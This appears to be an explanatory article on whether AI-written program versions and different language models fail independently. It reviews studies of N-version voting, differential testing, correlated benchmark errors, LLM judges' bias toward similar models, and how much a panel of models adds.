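The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, these versions wrongly report that the points do not fit.

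Changing the language or the agent system did little to separate the failures. These are the figures for pairs in which both versions failed at least once:

| Pair of versions | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|
| Same language | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Different languages | 81 of 146 (55%) |
| Same agent system | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Different agent systems | 87 of 158 (55%) |

Codex was the exception, since none of its 11 admitted versions failed on any input. Adding one of them to a comparison would have exposed the circle mistake.

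Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The specification seems less to blame for the circle mistake, because the question there is clear but easy to answer wrongly. Researchers could test the explanation by giving teams different specifications of the same task. Shape of Code's blog post on the experiment, *reliability via n version programming* (2026), notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but its author knew of no published study of the question.

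### What voting removed

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed.

Almost all of this improvement came from removing failures confined to one version. On average, a version failed on about 157 inputs because of the 419 shared failures (18/48 × 419) and on about 230 others, most of which came from the single worst program. Voting removed nearly all of the 230 but only about 26 of the 157. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, a group of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures instead of 131.

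The experiment used one specification and ran each combination once, so another run could have produced a different number of versions with the circle mistake.

### 224 contest problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered many more specifications: 224 programming contest problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages under three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced 900 programs per problem. The team discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 19% passed the basic tests but failed others, and the remaining 40% passed every test.

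The team compared the programs in pairs. Suppose that program i fails Fᵢ of T tests and program j fails Fⱼ. If the failures fall on the tests at random, the expected number of tests that both fail is

Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T.

For example, if one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they should share an average of 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures by chance. If the second program fails all four tests that the first one fails, they share twice as many. Nogueira and colleagues divide the excess by its standard deviation, about 0.82 here, to get a score of about 2.4. A score of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce.

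The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. About 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance predicts on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases. Some of the difference may arise because each problem had about 21 edge-case tests but only ten ordinary ones, and more tests tend to raise the score. The baseline also treats all tests as equally hard, and as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty are enough to produce more overlap than the baseline predicts.

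Using different models reduced the overlap in failures more than using different languages did, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average overlap score of 0.80, compared with 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but different programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

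### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of independent failures a majority vote achieves. They call this redundancy effectiveness:

realised gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

Here a program or a majority vote counts as reliable only if it passes every test for the problem. Suppose three programs each fail two of 20 tests, so none is reliable. If their failures were independent, the vote would pass a given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and all 20 with probability 0.972²⁰, or about 0.57. If the vote in fact passes all 20 tests for a quarter of such groups, the realised gain is 0.25 / 0.57, or about 0.44.

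That is close to what the study found:

| Versions in the vote | Realised gain, three versions | Realised gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting raised reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. If the programs had failed independently, reliability would have risen to about 0.95. No combination beat GPT-OSS alone, which reached 0.98. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Someone who wants one reliable program would therefore do better to find the strongest model than to hold a vote among several.

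A similar calculation on Ron and colleagues' failure counts gives a realised gain of about 0.66. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Nogueira and colleagues credit a vote only if it passes every test, but they are consistent. Voting removes mistakes that only a minority of the versions make, which can be most of the failures, but the mistakes that remain make the result far worse than it would be if the versions failed independently.

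### Pairing AI programs with human ones

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs by 14 models with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were common. For each kind of pair, they divided the average failure rate of one program by the rate at which both programs fail together. The higher the ratio, the less the failures overlap. These are the ratios for two of their three problems, each at a fixed average failure rate for single programs:

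| Pair | 3n+1 problem, 1 failure in 10,000 | Factovisors problem, 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In both cases, pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one worked best. Some of these pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

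Almeida and colleagues reached these low failure rates by discarding the less reliable programs, which left pools consisting largely of perfect ones. A high ratio can therefore result from having few faulty programs, even if those programs all fail in the same way. For example, if one program in 100 is faulty and every faulty program has the same bug, the ratio is 100. A tester who picks a second program at random benefits whether faulty programs are rare or fail differently, but only different failures help if both programs turn out to be faulty.

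Languages mattered more in this study than in the other two. On the 3n+1 problem, at an average of one failure in 20,000, pairs of AI programs in C++ and Java had a ratio of 44,378, compared with 193 for human pairs. The advantage was much smaller or reversed on the other problems. One plausible explanation is that switching languages helps with mistakes that depend on the language, whereas the circle mistake is the same in Pascal and Rust.

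### What comparing the programs can expose

Neither Ron and colleagues nor Nogueira and colleagues report how often coincident failures produced different wrong outputs, which a comparison could detect. In the launch interceptor programs, each output value is true or false, so versions that make the circle mistake on the same input almost certainly give the same wrong output. Under that assumption, the 17,296 groups of three divide as follows on the 419 inputs:

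| Versions with the mistake | Groups | Result of comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,060 | no mistake to find |
| 1 | 7,830 | the vote identifies the faulty version |
| 2 | 4,590 | the vote blames the correct version |
| 3 | 816 | no discrepancy |

A tester who investigates every discrepancy would therefore find the mistake in 94% of the groups that contain it, while a voting system would give the correct answer in only 59% of them.

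Many of the shared failures in the contest problems would be easy to notice. On one problem, 254 programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, many programs crashed because they reserved too much memory. The number of shared failures is therefore higher than the number of bugs a tester would miss.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs they examined failed in 16 different patterns, but most had relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. The 16 patterns therefore shouldn't be counted as 16 separate kinds of mistake. Differential testing can still detect programs that share a mistake if they fail on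 different inputs, because their outputs then disagree.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured directly what such comparisons find. They asked each of 16 models for ten programs per task, for 590 short Python tasks, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Let E be the probability that a random program by the model is wrong on a random input, and let I be the probability that two such programs disagree. They can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so

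I ≤ 2E.

A high I proves that the model makes errors, but a low I does not prove that it makes few.

On average, the programs disagreed on about two-thirds of the tasks on which the model made some error, so comparing them missed the other third. Writing more programs helped, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o, two programs per task exposed 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 70% to 72%, and 50 exposed 81% to 82%.

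*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives an example of a bug that comparing programs' outputs misses. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that processed a sequence backwards in different ways, but all three left the last element out of the total. The usual remedy is to add a program by another model, which helps only if that model does not make the same mistake.

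Programs written by different AI models can be wrong in the same way. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models write programs for 164 short problems, then chose one program for each problem from the largest group that behaved alike. All four programs behaved identically on 147 problems, and the chosen program was wrong on about seven of those. It was also wrong on about eight of the 17 problems where the programs differed. Nearly half of the wrong choices were therefore on problems where all four programs behaved identically, although the study compared them on only about 25 inputs per problem, and more inputs might have revealed differences in some of these cases.

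Ambiguous instructions are easier to detect. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that programs written by different models conflicted on 57% of cases in one set of deliberately ambiguous tasks, much as the Ethereum clients disagreed over the pairing function.

### How the researchers decided which outputs were wrong

All these failure counts depend on a reference program or a set of expected answers, either of which can contain the same mistakes as the programs under test. Ron and colleagues checked their reference program with 82 unit tests. If it had contained the circle mistake anyway, they would have counted the 18 faulty versions as correct on the 419 inputs and the other 30 as wrong.

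Two other launch conditions show that the reference program's interpretation of an ambiguous requirement can also be arbitrary. The specification is unclear about whether the angle between three points should be at most 180 degrees or can be the larger angle on the other side. As with the students' comparison of cosines, the choice matters only in borderline cases. Versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the larger angle and the reference program used the smaller one, so the researchers counted the differences as failures.

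Nogueira and colleagues took their expected outputs from human-written programs, which should expose a misreading that only AI models share. But a model generated the test inputs, so the tests may omit unusual cases that language models tend to overlook. The researchers reduced this risk by checking that the tests ran nearly all of the code in the human-written programs.

On Almeida and colleagues' third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, programs by commercial AI models failed at a high rate on 98 of the 99 tests, while programs written by humans failed much less often on most of the tests. The researchers suspect that the AI programs often calculated the correct result but did not print it in the exact format the tests required. If so, the failures would be weak evidence about the programs' arithmetic. But if the AI programs used the same wrong format, comparing them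 with each other would not have revealed the error.

Developers who let one model write both a program and its tests have a similar problem. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs by five models and asked the models to write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults. When the model had already written the faulty code, its tests detected about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. The researchers chose hard-to-detect faults, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary bugs.

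The usual criteria for judging a test, whether it passes and covers the code, can conceal a bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test that expects the wrong output passes on the faulty code. Developers who use these criteria will therefore keep that test.

### Five versions of a drawing program

*Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes a larger project that checked AI-written versions of a program against each other. Working alone in the evenings for seven weeks, Hickey used Claude to build five versions of a drawing application, including ones in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python. At startup, each version reads a shared specification of about 23,000 lines and builds its menus, panels and tools from it.

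The versions are far from independent. The same model family helped write them all, and they use the same interpreter for the specification, either directly or translated into another language. They still disagreed often enough to expose gaps in the specification. Hickey found many of these gaps by carrying out the same numbered steps in each version and comparing the results.

For example, a user can turn a green shape grey by reducing its saturation to zero. Grey has no hue, and the specification did not say whether the program should keep the old one. The Python and Rust versions reset it, so increasing the saturation again turned the shape red. The OCaml and Swift versions kept the green hue. Hickey noticed the difference within an hour of testing and changed the specification to require the program to keep the old hue.

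A similar gap affected colours made from cyan, magenta, yellow and black. When the user increased black to 100%, three of the four versions reset the other three values to zero, so reducing black again did not restore the original colour. The fourth version kept the values. A majority vote would have chosen the worse behaviour, but Hickey used the disagreement to find the problem and decided what the program should do.

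Hickey reports that comparing a second version with the first exposed most gaps in the specification. Adding a third revealed some subtler problems, and further versions mostly helped confirm that earlier corrections had reached every version. These results are a reasonable guide to finding instructions that the model interprets in more than one way. They do not apply to an instruction that is precise but wrong, because all five versions were written from the same file and would implement it the same way.

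## What does agreement between AI models show?

Researchers can also compare AI models by asking several of them the same question. Each model then corresponds to an implementation, and the answer key, if there is one, corresponds to the specification.

Models choose the same wrong answers much more often than they would by guessing at random. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from their shared data and methods, because mislabelled questions, tempting wrong options and the way researchers run a test can also make models agree.

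### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used records from two public leaderboards, which contain each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They looked at the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models had chosen the same option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong options at random |
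|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A Helm question has three wrong options out of four, so a model picking a wrong option at random would match another model's error one time in three. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, so the chance level is lower. Almost every pair of models made matching errors more often than chance would predict.

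These chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written test. Suppose one wrong option on each question attracts three-quarters of the wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally. Two models that choose independently would then agree on about 59% of the questions they both get wrong, almost exactly the Helm figure of 60%. The errors would be just as hard to detect, but that figure alone does not show that the models inherited them from a common source.

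Differences between pairs of models are better evidence of that. On HuggingFace, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. On Helm, being from the same company added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Agreement was about 5 points higher for each increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy, and higher still if both models were accurate.

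One pair of models on Helm looks like a case of shared code. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and gave the same answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are directly related. An investigator could check the version histories of two open-source compilers, but developers of proprietary models seldom publish anything comparable.

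### Why more accurate models agree more

Better models may share more errors because of a selection effect like the one in differential testing, which helps remove the bugs that implementations don't share and leaves the ones they do. Wrong answer labels can produce the same pattern even if the models have nothing in common. If a question is mislabeled, every model that answers it correctly is marked wrong for the same answer.

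Suppose that 2% of the questions in a four-option test have wrong labels. Two equally accurate models make mistakes independently and choose evenly among the wrong options. This is how often their answers match on the questions where both lose the mark:

| True error rate of each model | Same answer when both lose the mark |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 87% |

The agreement rises steeply as the models improve, because mislabelled questions make up more and more of their apparent errors.

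Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on several datasets, including one of carefully checked statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". That dataset has almost no wrong labels, yet the models' errors on it had an average correlation of 0.28.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

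Forecasting questions avoid the problem of tempting options, and events eventually settle them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and those of the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74.

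The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation hardly changed. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

The correlations do not support such a strong conclusion, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Imagine two forecasters who each give a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and suppose that half the outcomes are yes. The outcomes then have a variance of 1/4, and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12. Although the forecasts are unrelated, the correlation between the errors is

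(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

The errors of two random number generators would therefore correlate about as strongly as those of GPT-4o and Gemini. The models probably do share some errors, though, because they forecast much better than random numbers, and the common outcome alone should then produce a lower correlation. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A fairer test would compare forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and those that ended in no.

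A third dataset from Kim and colleagues has the same weakness. They asked 20 models to rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs, and hand-labelled 450 of the pairs. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ones were strongly correlated, but each model's difference on a pair is calculated from the same human rating, which can itself produce correlation.

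### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. If the judge uses its own answers as the key, it marks every error the two models share as correct. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and a weaker model is right on 600 of those 800. Both are wrong on the remaining 200 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 120 of them. The judge then marks 600 + 120 = 720 of the weaker model's answers as correct, a score of 72% instead of 60%.

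Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. Models more accurate than the judge tended to get scores that were too low, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A majority vote singles out the one correct date library in the same way.

Judges also favour similar models when they mark written answers instead of matching options. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing a key. They measured how similar each model was to the judge on a multiple-choice version of the same questions:

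similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of this measure, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An observed agreement of 0.91 then gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, also accounts for whether wrong answers match and for the probability each model assigns to each option.

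Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%. Choosing a judge from another company is not enough to remove the bias, because models from different companies can also be similar.

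Differences between models also helped in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two were less alike.

### What a larger panel adds

Adding more models to a comparison helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is roughly

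k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. It was 0.391 here, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Pairs of models from different developers were correlated almost as strongly as pairs from the same developer (0.39 compared with about 0.44), and each of the three most closely correlated pairs contained models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

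An average correlation between pairs also cannot show how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an example with three models that are each wrong on half the questions. Each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, exactly as independent models would be. Two very different situations fit these numbers:

| Models wrong on the same question | Share of questions, situation A | Share of questions, situation B |
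|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 |

In situation A, at least one of the three models is always right. In situation B, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. Examining the models in pairs would not distinguish the two situations.

Chen therefore counted joint failures directly, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, the expected rate was about 2.3%. The models' wrong answers may have differed, in which case comparing them would still have exposed the failures.

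Grading errors might also explain some of the 17. Chen's grading program looked for an answer that matched the key, and an earlier version misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points because it misread long answers. Chen corrected that fault, but any grader that rejects a right answer in an unexpected form can mark every model wrong at once. For a separate set of 63 programming problems, Chen reduced this risk by keeping only those for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models in that test still failed five of the 63.

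### Which causes carry over to AI models

The common causes of bugs in ordinary software have plausible counterparts in AI models, but researchers have measured the effects of only some of them:

| Cause in ordinary software | Counterpart in AI models | Link to shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or mistaken specification | Ambiguous questions, wrong answer labels | measured in part |
| Shared code | Common base model | measured as an association |
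| Shared code | Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | proposed |
| Shared conformance suite | Common benchmarks and graders | proposed |

In Kohli's experiment, at least 80% of the people had agreed on the answer for 179 of the sentence pairs. The panel was worth about 2.7 independent votes on these pairs, compared with 2.2 on all of them. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain some of the shared errors, but most of the dependence remains when the answer is fairly clear.

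A common base model is the closest counterpart to shared code. One of Meta's Llama models that can process images was built on a text-only Llama model, and when both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Most pairs of models have a less obvious connection. The association with architecture that Kim and colleagues found could come from the design itself, shared weights or similar training data, and their regression does not separate these.

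Distillation could copy a model's mistakes along with its knowledge, as a faithful translation of a program copies its bugs. None of these studies measured how many shared errors distillation causes or isolated the effect of common training data. Spiro proposes common training data, similar architectures and similar training from human feedback as reasons for the similar forecasts.

The argument that common benchmarks and graders cause shared errors is also theoretical. If several developers improve their models against the same tests, errors that the tests miss can survive in all the models, as Popov and Littlewood's model predicts for ordinary software. A grader that rewards a particular mistake could also introduce it into every model trained with that grader. Researchers could measure this by training otherwise identical models with the same grader or with different ones, then comparing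 their errors on new questions.

### Errors that come from the test itself

Sometimes the models share only the conditions of the test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, which might indicate that several models lack the same piece of knowledge. Before counting a group as evidence of this, Ali accounted for differences in the models' overall ability and the questions' difficulty.

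Ali first asked one model the same questions many times. The model's knowledge did not change between runs, so a missing fact could not make a group of questions succeed together in one run and fail together in another. Ali found no such groups when every answer used its own random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Groups appeared when all the questions in a run used the same seed. A random draw that favoured the letter B on one question could then favour B on many others. Groups also appeared when all the questions in a run used the same worked examples.

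Ali then gave 500 questions to 24 models. The clearest group depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so seemed able to answer the questions whose correct answer was A. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in all four arrangements, a weak pattern remained, which depended largely on two pairs of near-duplicate models.

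These results do not contradict those of Kim and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose, and treated a question that most models fail as simply difficult. The test was also too weak to detect small groups of questions. But the study shows that a shared pattern of errors can come from a random seed or a bias towards one answer letter, and that researchers should rule these out before they attribute the pattern to common training.

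Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for letter preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. The expected figures show how often the wrong answers would match if each model kept its preferences among letters but the answers were otherwise unrelated:

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
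| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

Letter preferences alone are therefore unlikely to explain the matches with Haiku and Sonnet, while the result for Opus could more easily be due to chance. With at most 15 shared failures per pair, the percentages are very imprecise. The calculation also does not account for tempting wrong answers. Ding notes that a few questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled.

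### Where models differ from ordinary implementations

When C compilers or certificate validators disagree, an investigator can consult a written standard. Many questions that people put to AI models have no such standard. For example, no document settles how well a résumé fits a job, so a model's "error" is its difference from the ratings of particular people. If 20 models agree with each other but disagree with those people, the models may share a bias, or the people may be biased.

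A compiler normally gives the same output each time it processes the same program, but a model's answer can change from run to run, so two models may share an error in one comparison and not in the next. If one model gives a particular wrong answer in 60% of its runs and another gives it in 50%, there is a 30% chance that they agree on it in a single comparison. Repeating the question would soon reveal a disagreement.

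Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reveal errors that it makes consistently. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected by asking models in the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on about three-quarters of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent on the same questions, but 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong. A model's agreement with itself was still some evidence that its answer was correct.

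The form of the answer matters too. A short list of options makes accidental agreement more likely, as with certificate validators, but it also lets models guess correctly, which can hide how many of them don't know the answer. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, all 18 models failed on ten questions. A panel of five models graded the written answers by majority vote. The number of questions that every model failed ranged from three under more lenient grading rules to 19 under stricter ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

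### What disagreement can still find

Disagreement can expose an error no matter how closely related the models are. The nine models in Kohli's panel all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their answer was right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority answer was right only 63.1% of the time. The panel made about 29 errors on the unanimous pairs and 251 on the disputed ones. Checking only the disputed pairs would catch about 90% of the panel's errors, but those pairs are 68% of the total.

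Disagreement helped even on some of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, because the models gave different wrong answers on about 22 of them.

With two models, the chance of finding an error depends on how accurate each one is as well as on how closely their errors are related. Suppose that p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of false claims that each model accepts, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues write the proportion that both accept as

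p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failures, with a correlation in place of the covariance. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, so comparing them exposes only about half of the better model's errors. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one that lowers the correlation to 0.2 raises that share to about 64%.

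In practice, using a model from another family helped little. Gorbett and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the proportion of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that proportion rose slightly. On average, a second probe exposed about two-fifths of the better probe's errors.

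A tester can find some of the remaining errors without an answer key by asking about opposite claims. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and a tester could prove from such contradictions that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

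Testers can also choose models that are more likely to disagree. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similarly 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. A compression program can store two texts together in less space if they have patterns in common. The researchers used this saving to compare each pair of models, after allowing for the length of the texts and the characters in them.

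They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks, five times each to limit the effect of any unusual run. Because some wrong options are tempting, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair would share a wrong answer by chance. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest (average correlation −0.22). When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy.
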